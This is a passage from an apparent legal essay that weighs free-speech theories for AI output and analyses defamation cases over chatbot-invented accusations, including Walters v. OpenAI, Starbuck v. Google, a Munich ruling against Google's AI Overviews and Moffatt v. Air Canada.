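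Dead authors are a serious difficulty for Salib's theory. Machiavelli was a foreigner and is long dead, so under the theory he is a speaker without rights, and his readers should have only the weak protection of *Kleindienst*. Salib could reply that living publishers and booksellers adopt Machiavelli's words when they sell them. No one adopts a chatbot's answer before it reaches the user, unless the company that offers the chatbot counts as its publisher.

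Volokh thinks AI output may count as the company's speech. AI companies choose training data, adjust the model using human ratings and build in safeguards, much as a newspaper's founder hires reporters and sets the editorial direction. Barthold compares an AI company to the organizers of the St. Patrick's Day parade in *Hurley* (1995). The Supreme Court protected them even though they let in many groups and edited none of their themes. He also cites Google's Gemini, which produced images of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in early 2024. People blamed Google for expressing an opinion, and Google changed the system.

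The Gemini episode shows that a company can have a view about some kinds of output and act on it, but not that Google had a view about each picture, let alone about rootworms. The parade is a better precedent for Barthold because its organizers did not need a single message. But the marchers, unlike chatbots, were people with speech rights of their own. The provider's claim is therefore most convincing when a law targets choices the company made, such as a decision to avoid racist jokes, and least convincing when it targets a chemical formula that the company's staff tried to keep the model from producing.

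xAI has claimed much more. According to Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the company told a federal court in Colorado in spring 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's outputs are protected speech. The word "every" is hard to defend. Building a chatbot involves choices about electricity, data storage and security, and even Barthold accepts that government may regulate those.

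Volokh also defends AI output as a tool for users' own speech, since people use chatbots to draft and edit what they later publish. He compares AI programs to cameras. Federal appeals courts have protected the right to film police officers in public because a recording can become part of what someone later says. Salib agrees that AI programs are tools but disagrees with Volokh about which test courts should apply to laws restricting them. A camera ban applies whatever the camera would have shown, but a rule about AI output usually covers a particular subject. This makes Volokh's demand for stricter review more plausible than it would be for a rule about the machine alone.

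Barthold admits that AI agents may one day operate so far from human direction that no person exercises editorial control over their output. In that case, he would base free-speech protection on readers' rights alone. For example, he claims a right to see what AI agents post to one another on Moltbook, a social network built for them.

### Government control over a model's opinions

The most forceful objection to the no-speech theories is Barthold's argument that if output is not speech, officials could dictate what a chatbot must say as well as what it must not. He compares this to the library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where books disappear and new editions of old histories arrive, except that a model's owner could make such changes quickly and without anyone noticing. A president could require chatbots to say that the 2020 election was stolen, or to refuse to discuss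 Gaza. A president with other politics could require image generators to show Vikings as racially diverse, as Gemini did.

An executive order of July 2025 requires language models used by the federal government to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "destructive" ideology. Barthold, who cites the order, thinks it might be constitutional because a government may control its own speech, and asks readers to imagine it applying to every model in the country. In March 2026 a Minnesota bill proposed amending the state constitution so that its right to free speech "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Barthold notes that no state can remove federal protection this way, but the bill shows that some legislators find the idea attractive.

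Salib opposes political control of AI output. He advises lawmakers to regulate factual accuracy rather than orthodoxy, and to avoid special rules for racist output where a general rule against threats would do. He also calls restrictions on particular viewpoints "especially pernicious", even when only a listener's interest is at stake. But he relies on *Kleindienst*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that excluded people from the country because they advocated communism, a clear case of viewpoint discrimination. Salib suggests that this part of the decision may have depended on immigration and national security. If a judge disagreed, Salib's theory would leave users with little protection against political control of their chatbots, and the theory of Atkinson and colleagues might leave them with none.

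A company would also find it harder to resist a government order to insert a message into its chatbot's output. It would normally argue that the government cannot force it to speak, but under these theories the chatbot's words are not the company's speech.

Barthold writes as though the only alternative to full protection were none, but Salib would still require the government to have a genuine, non-pretextual reason or to pass intermediate scrutiny. An order to endorse a false account of an election should fail either test. The danger is subtler orders, such as one to present "balanced" accounts of a disputed subject, because officials can easily find a respectable reason for them.

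### Proving that a person stood behind the words

Becca Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asks how anyone would apply the no-speech theories, leaving aside whether they are correct. If the law protects only words that a person wrote or adopted, someone has to determine which words those are.

She imagines a state that requires a conspicuous label on machine-generated election advocacy but exempts identical advocacy that a person wrote or adopted. Weeks ago, a campaign volunteer set an AI agent running with one instruction, to promote a candidate. The agent now drafts and posts its own messages, and no human has selected or approved them. If the original instruction counts as adoption, the label burdens the volunteer's speech and the state must justify it. If it doesn't count, the volunteer's constitutional objection is much weaker. Branum goes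 through the evidence that an official might use to decide:

- A classifier estimates whether text resembles a model's writing. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was so inaccurate, and researchers have found that such tools disproportionately misjudge people who are not native English speakers. Even a perfect classifier could not show whether someone had edited or approved the text.
- A provenance record, such as one that follows the C2PA standard backed by Adobe and Microsoft, gives a file a signed history. It shows how the file was made and altered, but not who takes responsibility for what it says.
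- A personhood credential shows that a real person is present, possibly without revealing who. That person can still post text that a model wrote from start to finish.

None of these would show that the volunteer stood behind a particular post, so the law would need a default for doubtful cases. If it treated a post as unprotected until the speaker proved they stood behind it, even people who had written every word themselves would have to provide that proof. Anonymous writers might have to give up their anonymity, which the Supreme Court described in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

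Branum expects institutions to fall back on the easier question of whether a real person is present. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already scans irises to answer it and says it has verified nearly 18 million people. Her main legal worry is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before viewing sexual material online. Minors had no right to the material, so the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. A state that allowed only verified humans to post on large platforms could similarly argue that machine output has no protection and that the burden of verifying every human is incidental to keeping it out.

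This objection has little force against the laws that Salib mainly has in mind. When regulators test a model before release, or a family sues a chatbot's provider, everybody knows that an AI produced the words. Branum acknowledges this, and adds that an agency with subpoena power can often find out whether an AI wrote the text in a single disputed case. Her argument applies to rules that sort millions of posts by unknown authors. Any labeling rule that exempts humans would raise the same problem of proof, even if courts gave AI output full protection. Under the no-speech theories, however, courts would apply a weaker test to the identity checks that would follow. How much weaker depends on *Paxton*, which Barthold reads as limited to sexual material that is obscene for minors.

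### Proposals that look for a human contribution

Some writers want to keep human speech fully protected and hold companies responsible for what their AI systems produce. The political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier accuse AI companies of calling output speech when a state tries to regulate it and denying responsibility for it when somebody sues. xAI calls Grok's outputs protected speech, but when Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, the company blamed a code update independent of the model. Google told American courts for two decades that its search results are its own opinion, then responded to a defamation suit in Minnesota by saying that its AI had only summarized the web. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions.

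A company can consistently call its chatbot's answers speech while warning that they contain errors, just as a newspaper can claim freedom of the press while denying that it was careless. But a company contradicts itself if it claims to be a speaker to avoid regulation and a mere conduit to avoid liability. Volokh avoids this contradiction. He treats the output as presumptively protected, but thinks Section 230 gives AI companies no immunity for it because their own programs compose it.

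Stanger and Schneier propose a law with three parts:

- A company that builds an automated system or puts it to use answers for what the system produces, except where a person has adopted the output.
- When a platform ranks posts to maximize engagement, the law treats the ranking as the platform's own conduct.
- Machine-generated political messages must disclose their origin.

The exception for adoption, read literally, is too generous to companies. If the club newsletter's editor prints a chatbot's false claim about the treasurer, the editor has adopted it, and the provider would escape liability even though its model invented the claim. The disclosure rule would also need the proof that Branum finds missing in the campaign volunteer's case.

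Stanger and Schneier start from the premise that the First Amendment presumes a speaker who can be persuaded, shamed or jailed. Volokh's example of dead authors contradicts this, because their writing is protected even though none of those things can happen to them. Stanger and Schneier are more persuasive about accountability. They cite a young woman whom Massachusetts convicted of manslaughter in 2017 for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. Her case also shows that a court can punish someone for their words without denying that those words are speech.

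An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026 suggests that courts apply a test from copyright law before they treat AI output as protected speech. The US Copyright Office considers how much a person contributed creatively and how predictably the output followed from that person's choices. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that only a human can be an author under copyright law, after Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his AI system as its sole author. Salib had already noticed that the Copyright Office's reasoning about users closely resembled his own.

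Under this test, a journalist who drafts an article and has AI tighten the prose is a speaker. An artist who works through hundreds of prompts gets protection for selecting and arranging the results, but not for the raw images. A campaign worker who sends out a swarm of agents with a general goal fails the test, and a website that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day after a token review presumably does too. To avoid discouraging people who write with AI, the essay proposes a presumption that someone is a speaker once they show a meaningful contribution through chat logs or earlier drafts. Output produced faster than any human could oversee would face the opposite presumption.

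This is more workable than a flat rule, and the presumptions partly answer Branum's objection. Writers would still have to keep records, though, and anonymous writers might have to hand them over. A more serious weakness is that copyright and free-speech law do different things. Copyright lets an author stop others from copying a work. Thaler lost that power when he lost his case, but everyone else could still look at the picture. If he lost First Amendment protection for it, the government could ban it. Free-speech law also protects bare facts, which copyright does not.

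The essay responds to the argument from listeners by arguing that the leading cases all involved human speakers. It cites a court's rejection of a claimed right to hear from captive macaques, and *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court refused to let people sue over a general interest in hearing others. But *Murthy* concerned who may sue, and a tenant whose chatbot refused to explain eviction law because a statute forbade it would have a specific complaint.

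### Speech without a speaker in human-rights law

International human-rights law offers a way to protect readers of AI output without first identifying an author. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone the freedom "to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", and the European Convention on Human Rights has similar wording. A person who questions a chatbot is seeking information. A court could therefore find that a ban on certain answers interferes with her rights without deciding whether the chatbot, or anybody else, was speaking.

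The result resembles Salib's protection for listeners, but the test is stricter. A European government would have to show that its rule was necessary and proportionate, whereas under *Kleindienst* a legitimate and genuine reason may be enough. A rule against weapons recipes, including the margin for tear gas and rat poison, would have a good chance of passing, but an order to give the official account of an election would almost certainly fail. A reader also would not need to prove that a person wrote the words before the court considered her claim.

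This approach depends on reading "information and ideas" to include text that nobody composed, which the treaties neither require nor rule out. It also gives judges a good deal of discretion, because they could accept that AI output is covered but give it little weight on the grounds that no person is expressing anything. Providers would have trouble predicting how much weight it would get.

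## False accusations by AI in Starbuck v. Google and the Munich ruling

A court can decide some lawsuits over AI output without settling whether the output is speech. Government may restrict defamatory speech, so someone falsely accused by a chatbot can sue either way. The plaintiff's difficulty is proving fault, which under American defamation law depends on what the publisher knew or should have checked. When software invents an accusation, usually nobody at the company has seen it before it reaches a reader.

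In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about a false accusation by AI. A year later, a Munich court ruled against Google in another. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let Starbuck v. Google continue without deciding who should win.

### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

Each American state has its own defamation law, but the main elements are similar. In the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five: the statement is defamatory, the defendant published it to a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party understands it as defamatory, and it causes injury. Publication requires only one recipient, so a chatbot's private answer to a single user can count. Under the doctrine of defamation per se, Delaware does not require proof of particular losses for certain grave accusations.

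The First Amendment adds the fault requirement. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a civil-rights advertisement that contained errors about the local police. The Supreme Court held that a public official must prove actual malice, and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. It does not require spite, and the plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A private person, such as the football club treasurer, can usually win by proving negligence. But under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may not impose liability without any fault, at least when the statement concerns a public matter. If AI output has full First Amendment protection, *Gertz* would also conflict with a law that made providers strictly liable for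 every false accusation.

An organization has no single state of mind, so *Sullivan* also requires the plaintiff to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. The newspaper had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court did not treat this as knowledge, because the staff who accepted the advertisement had not checked them. By the same reasoning, accurate information about the treasurer somewhere in a model's training data would not show that anyone at the provider knew its answer was false. The responsible people at a newspaper are usually a reporter and an editor, but it is much less clear who they are at an AI company.

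### ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Walters

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio program about gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes what happened. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet connection and could not read the file, but it produced a summary when he repeated the request. The summary identified Walters as the foundation's treasurer and said the lawsuit accused him of embezzlement, though the real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement.

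Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, already had a copy of the complaint, and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason allowed the suit to proceed in 2024 without explaining why, according to Reason's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. After the parties gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. She gave three independent grounds.

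First, a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way, because ChatGPT had said it could not open the link and had mentioned its knowledge cutoff date, and because OpenAI repeatedly warned users about errors. An expert for OpenAI testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", according to the ABA Journal.

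The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since no amount of care could then protect a developer. She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice and could not. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations* quotes her as saying that the company's warnings "negate any possibility" of a jury finding actual malice.

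The last ground was damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him. He also could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks Walters's case was so weak that he should never have brought it and that other courts can learn only a little from it. The treasurer's case would be stronger on almost every point. A resident who asks a chatbot about the treasurer may have no inside knowledge and no reason to spend ninety minutes checking. The treasurer is a private person, may lose the position, and can ask for a correction before suing.

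### How much a disclaimer should count

The weight *Walters* gives to warnings could have a wider effect than any other part of the ruling. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little point in bringing these lawsuits, since every large provider has disclaimers. OpenAI's terms, for example, tell users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth". A commentary published by AEI saw a benefit in the ruling because it gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

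Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI with a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is a good test of whether AI and human speech are held to the same standard. A person who passes on a damaging rumor does not escape liability by admitting doubt, and a newspaper could not protect itself by printing "this paper may contain errors" in every issue. A general warning applies equally to true and false answers, so it does not help a reader tell them apart. Riehl also received a much more useful warning, that ChatGPT could not read the document he was asking about. A court could follow Cason on specific warnings like that one and still give little weight to a general disclaimer in small print.

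Disclaimers may also become less convincing as AI products improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that the more people trust AI, the harder it will be to argue that a reasonable user would not take its answers as fact. Tedone, a lawyer in England, adds that Walters would probably have struggled there too, for a different reason. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is difficult to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

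### Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist in Tennessee, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for $15 million. A Google spokesperson said the same day that the claims mostly concerned errors by Bard, an earlier chatbot, "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). But the 22 statements he is suing over, which Judge Adams calls the Outputs, all date from between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Like Judge Conway in *Garcia*, she had to take Starbuck's allegations as true at this stage.

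Nine of the 22 statements concerned sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. According to others, he had a criminal record, had falsely claimed military service, had an ex-wife who obtained a restraining order against him, and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says Google's AI invented all of this, including the sources it cited. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

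Starbuck's complaints to Google began in December 2023, when he wrote on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, that Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him that day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google meanwhile merged Bard into the newer Gemini. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department. The first five of the listed Outputs appeared on August 14.

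Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown publication, actual malice or damages. For this motion only, Google assumed that an AI output "can be defamatory", so Adams expressly took no position on whether it can be.

Delaware also requires little of a plaintiff at this stage. A complaint survives if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", which Delaware's courts describe as closer to possible than to probable. Federal courts apply a somewhat higher standard, requiring a claim to be plausible. Volokh's discussion of the case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) covers Delaware's pleading rules, which the summary calls "unusually permissive". Adams denied Google's motion in full on July 24, 2026, and most of her reasoning depends on this low standard.

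### The 2,843,917 recipients

Starbuck relied partly on two strangers to show publication. One asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot. Both said a Google AI tool was their source. Starbuck did not name them, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that finding them might be a problem later. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet.

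Starbuck also alleged that Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 different users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that, according to the rest of his complaint, constantly produced false claims about him. Adams answered that rejecting the figure would mean assuming the AI's output was never true, and she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favor. She thought it at least possible that the system tracked its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated into giving that answer.

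This may be a correct reading of Delaware's rules, but the figure is poor evidence. A language model does not ordinarily have access to its maker's usage records, and it can invent an exact number as easily as it can invent a restraining order. Even if the count were right, it would cover people who received "something false" about Starbuck, not necessarily any of the 22 Outputs. Adams acknowledged this gap and filled it with another inference in Starbuck's favor. Google's logs should settle the matter during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

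Google cited *Walters* to argue that someone must have believed the accusation. Adams said that Delaware law requires proof only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not that anybody believed it. She also refused to consider Google's disclaimers for the time being, because nothing before her showed their wording, their prominence or who had seen them. The two judges do not disagree about much, since Cason had ruled on disclaimers with a full record of one conversation.

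### Whose knowledge counts as Google's

Both sides accepted, again for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove that the people responsible for the Outputs acted with actual malice. Adams noted that there is little case law on attributing malice to the people responsible "in the context of an alleged AI defamer".

The letters to Google's legal department are Starbuck's most promising evidence. Adams said he might win if the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the AI's output, and those people could have acted but did nothing. Google said its lawyers are not responsible for what Gemini writes, but Adams would not assume this, since managing such a tool is a team effort. Nobody had given her the letters, so she did not know what was in them. Their contents may decide the case, because a letter about one false accusation,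 such as involvement in the Capitol riot, would not give Google's staff knowledge that a later accusation about a nonexistent shooting was false.

Starbuck also alleges that Google meant to defame him. He says its AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Before discovery, Adams would not rule out that the system could examine its own design and had reported on it accurately, though she called the theory sensational. The title of Calvert's article comes from this idea of a chatbot that "rats out its maker". The alleged admission has the same weakness as the user count, because a model that readily produces false confessions of other people's crimes may as readily produce one for its maker, especially when a user is looking for one. If the claim is true, Google's internal documents and its engineers' testimony will be far better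 proof of it.

Adams also counted the invented sources in Starbuck's favor, because courts have often accepted fabrication as evidence of malice. That inference works for human reporters because a reporter who invents a source knows it doesn't exist, but when a language model invents one, there may be no one who knows. Applying the same rule unchanged would be stricter on Google than on a reporter, since it would attribute to the company knowledge that none of its employees had.

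In other situations the same rule is more lenient toward AI. No employee reads an answer before the user does, so a provider can hardly have actual malice about a new falsehood unless someone designed the system to produce it. A public figure has no remedy until after a complaint, and perhaps not even then if the next answer is different. Defenders of parity can reply that *Sullivan* also leaves many victims of honest newspaper errors without a remedy. The Court accepted this so that critics of public officials would not have to censor themselves. An AI company that feared lawsuits might likewise stop answering questions about politicians, and its users would lose true information as well as false. However, the newspaper at least had someone who could have checked the sentence before it was published.

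A proposal in Delaware may make the question even harder. Claims Journal (2026) noted that less than two weeks before the ruling, state officials had proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms. If such a firm published a libel, there might be no employee for a court to attribute the malice to.

### Damages and the remaining questions

Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Tennessee, unlike Delaware, never presumes injury from a defamatory statement. Adams found she did not need to choose between the two states' laws. Tennessee's supreme court accepts emotional distress as injury, and Starbuck had described his fear that someone might attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit. He linked this fear to the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator, and to death threats against himself.

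The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence. Adams did not find that the Outputs defamed Starbuck, that anyone besides him saw a particular Output, or that Google was at fault.

A federal court in Illinois may also reach some of these questions. James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above its search results) said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene is a limited public figure and must prove actual malice. His amended complaint says that he complained to Google several times in 2025, that Google apologized privately for an "unknown error", and that in June 2026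 an AI Overview again said he was serving life without parole. If he can prove this, his case will test notice more clearly than Starbuck's, because the same falsehood returned a year after Google had heard about it.

### The Munich court's order against Google

The Munich I Regional Court was the first of these courts to rule against a provider after weighing the statements themselves, though only in interim proceedings. Its judgment of May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), case number 26 O 869/26, concerned a publishing house and a subsidiary that sells books and magazines. When someone typed the publisher's trading name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent name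 changes to avoid identification. It also linked the publisher to two other firms that, according to a sworn statement, had no connection to it. Google listed a law firm's warning about somebody else as the first source.

The publishers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. By then the overviews had changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. But Google had not promised to stop, with a penalty for breaking the promise, and it could not rule out that the old statements would return, so the court ordered it not to repeat most of them. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000.

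German law made this easier than an American plaintiff would expect. The publishers sought an injunction, not damages, which would generally have required intent or negligence. Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets a court order anyone who interferes with a protected right to stop, even if that person was not at fault, and German courts apply it to attacks on reputation. What Google's employees knew was therefore irrelevant. The court also put the burden on Google to show that the damaging factual claims were credible, and customer complaints on review sites were not enough.

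The main dispute was over whose statements the AI Overviews contained. German law distinguishes a "direct interferer", whose own conduct causes the harm, from an "indirect interferer", which only contributes to harm caused by someone else. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court treated search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after specific notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule applied to its AI Overviews.

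The judges refused, first because an overview does much more than help people find pages. This one answered yes to the question, summarized and evaluated the results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and advised readers what to do. Some of its claims, including the link to the other firms, appeared on none of the pages Google cited. Only Google could influence the system and its algorithms, so the court attributed the statements to Google.

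The court then found that none of the reasons for the search-engine privilege applied. The 2018 decision had protected search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, and because they could not realistically check pages written by strangers. But users can do without an AI Overview, since the ordinary links are still there, and Google can compare its own summary with the pages underneath it. The privilege would also leave victims without protection in many cases. The publishers could not sue the owners of the cited websites, who had never made the accusation. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some research to disprove.

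At the hearing, Google argued that users could check an overview by following its links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court held that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if further research would refute it. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines, because many people read no further. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check all the links. This also answers the disclaimer argument in the American cases well, because Google offers overviews so that people can rely on a quick summary. A conspicuous warning inside the overview might still have made some difference in Munich, since the court mentioned that there was none.

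Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory is unusual for a search engine but not for a publisher, and the court essentially decided that Google had become a publisher.

The ruling is an interim injunction by a court of first instance. Xpert.Digital quotes a response, apparently Google's: "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal." A higher court could still return to the rule that a duty arises only after notice. The Munich judges said Google would have lost even under that rule, because it had received notice and still had not compared the overview with its sources.

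### Can a machine-made opinion be free speech?

The court classified some of the sentences as opinions, including the one about dubious business practices. German law protects opinions, even harsh or unreasonable ones, more strongly than factual claims, so the judges had to weigh Google's freedom of opinion against the publishers' reputation.

The Munich court accepted that Google, though a foreign company, could in principle invoke the right to free speech. But the court gave that right less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion, which did not express any person's conviction. It saw offering AI search as mainly a business activity for Google, and an exercise of free speech only secondarily, if at all. The AI-generated opinion also rested on false claims, which reduced its protection further.

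The judges followed the European method, in which free expression law covers the output but the absence of a human view counts against it when courts weigh it against other interests. Salib and other supporters of weaker protection might welcome the result, but the judges reached it without saying that machine output is not speech. They also rejected part of the publishers' request out of concern for free expression, refusing to ban a conclusion that they thought readers might draw for themselves.

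This part of the judgment has a gap, though, because the court weighed only Google's interest in stating an opinion and said nothing about what people searching for the publisher might gain from a critical assessment. Considering that benefit would hardly have changed the outcome here, since the assessment rested on false facts. But it could matter when an AI system summarizes genuine complaints and harshly calls a company unreliable. A consumer journalist who wrote the same sentence would be fully protected by the right to free opinion, while Google might not be under the Munich approach. On factual claims, by contrast, the court treated Google much as it would treat a newspaper.

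### The same sentence in a newspaper, a search result and an AI answer

The treasurer's legal position would depend heavily on whether the sentence about the treasurer stealing from the club appeared in a local newspaper, in an ordinary search result quoting a stranger's blog, or in an AI answer.

| Where the sentence appears | American suit for damages | German request for an injunction |
|---|---|---|
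| Newspaper article | Possible if the treasurer proves at least negligence | Possible without proof of fault |
| Ordinary search result | Section 230 protects the search engine | Possible only after notice of an obvious violation |
| AI answer | Probably possible if the treasurer proves negligence by people at the provider | Possible without proof of fault, if other courts follow Munich |

So the argument is largely about which existing rule fits an AI answer, and less about creating a stricter one. Google asked the Munich court to apply the rule for search engines. The court instead applied the rule for publishers, which is stricter than the one Google was used to but no stricter than the one a human author would face.

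In the United States, Section 230 raises the same issue, because it does not protect a service for material it helped create. On a plain reading, a company whose model composes a new accusation has no immunity for it. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the discussion with Volokh, Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. The ruling in *Bouck* about Meta's advertising tool also supports this reading. Adams attributes three arguments to Google in *Starbuck*, and immunity is not among them. That omission does not mean Google conceded the point, and Adams does not resolve whether immunity applies.

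A company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. This argument is weakest when no one wrote the accusation, as with the embezzlement claim about Walters or the connection between the Munich publisher and the other firms. It is more plausible when an AI Overview accurately condenses a libelous blog post, because courts have generally asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and in that case the blogger supplied the libel. But the wording is new, and a confident summary at the top of the page may persuade readers who would have distrusted the blog. No appeals court has settled this, so Section 230 may cover some of what AI systems write.

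### A duty to correct after notice

One way to fit AI into existing law is to rely on notice. Once someone reports a false answer, the provider's staff know about it. If the same falsehood continues, a court can examine what they knew, much as it would with an editor. Adams pointed out that courts already treat a refusal to retract as possible evidence of actual malice, and Georgia's rule on punitive damages gave Walters a reason to ask for a correction first. For public figures, notice may be the only realistic route under *Sullivan*.

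False AI answers are harder to correct than a newspaper article because a model composes each answer anew. The two overviews in the Munich case, six days apart, used different wording and made partly different accusations, and Starbuck complained of 22 statements. A provider could block every answer that mentions the person, but this would block true information and answers about anyone else with the same name. Complaints can also be false. A politician might report an accurate statement about a conviction, and a cautious company might remove it rather than investigate. The immunity for online forums avoids this pressure to remove true statements.

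The Munich court suggested a narrower duty that avoids some of these problems. Google only had to compare the overview with the pages it cited, not find out everything about the publisher's business, and could have seen that the pages did not support the overview. An employee could make that comparison quickly, perhaps with software, and a politician could not use the duty to remove a well-sourced fact. The duty would help less with a chatbot that answers from its training data and cites nothing.

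Notice also comes too late for some people. The treasurer will not see an answer that a chatbot gives privately to a neighbor or a prospective employer, and may learn of it only after losing a job. A newspaper article is different because the person it accuses can see it too.

### Negligence and the Air Canada decision

Under a negligence standard, a company can be liable for the first false answer, because liability depends on what the company should have done rather than what it knew. A small Canadian case is one of the clearest examples. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

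In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customer to ensure that its chatbot's information was accurate. The tribunal did not ask whether any employee knew about the chatbot's answer. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility to the chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The Munich court later reasoned similarly about links under an AI Overview. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages.

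Air Canada would probably also have been liable if an employee had given him the same wrong advice, so the ruling in practice held AI and human speech to the same standard. But the case was easier than a defamation case because the airline knew its own fare rules and had a relationship with the customer who relied on them. OpenAI has no list of facts about every club treasurer, and the treasurer has never dealt with OpenAI.

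Reasonable care is hard to define for a provider. Cason rejected the claim that releasing an imperfect chatbot is negligent in itself, and the comparison with newspapers supports her, since every newspaper knows it will sometimes print mistakes. But a newspaper usually has a person who reads each story. A provider has to exercise care in designing the system, and a court would need a way to judge that design other than by whether one answer was wrong.

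Industry practice is a doubtful standard for courts to judge AI companies by. Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets that standard itself, while smaller firms may struggle to meet it. He also expects such lawsuits to be expensive, because the parties would dispute what the industry is and which new techniques a firm should have adopted.

More specific failures would be easier to judge. ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not read a document and then summarized it. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI cited sources that do not exist, which Google could presumably test for automatically. In the Munich case, the cited article did not mention the publisher. A private plaintiff with expert evidence about what such checks would cost and how many errors they would prevent might prove negligence without showing that anybody saw the answer in advance. Walters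 offered no such evidence, so it remains open how a similar case would end if the plaintiff did.

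## The lawsuits over ChatGPT and the Florida State University shooting

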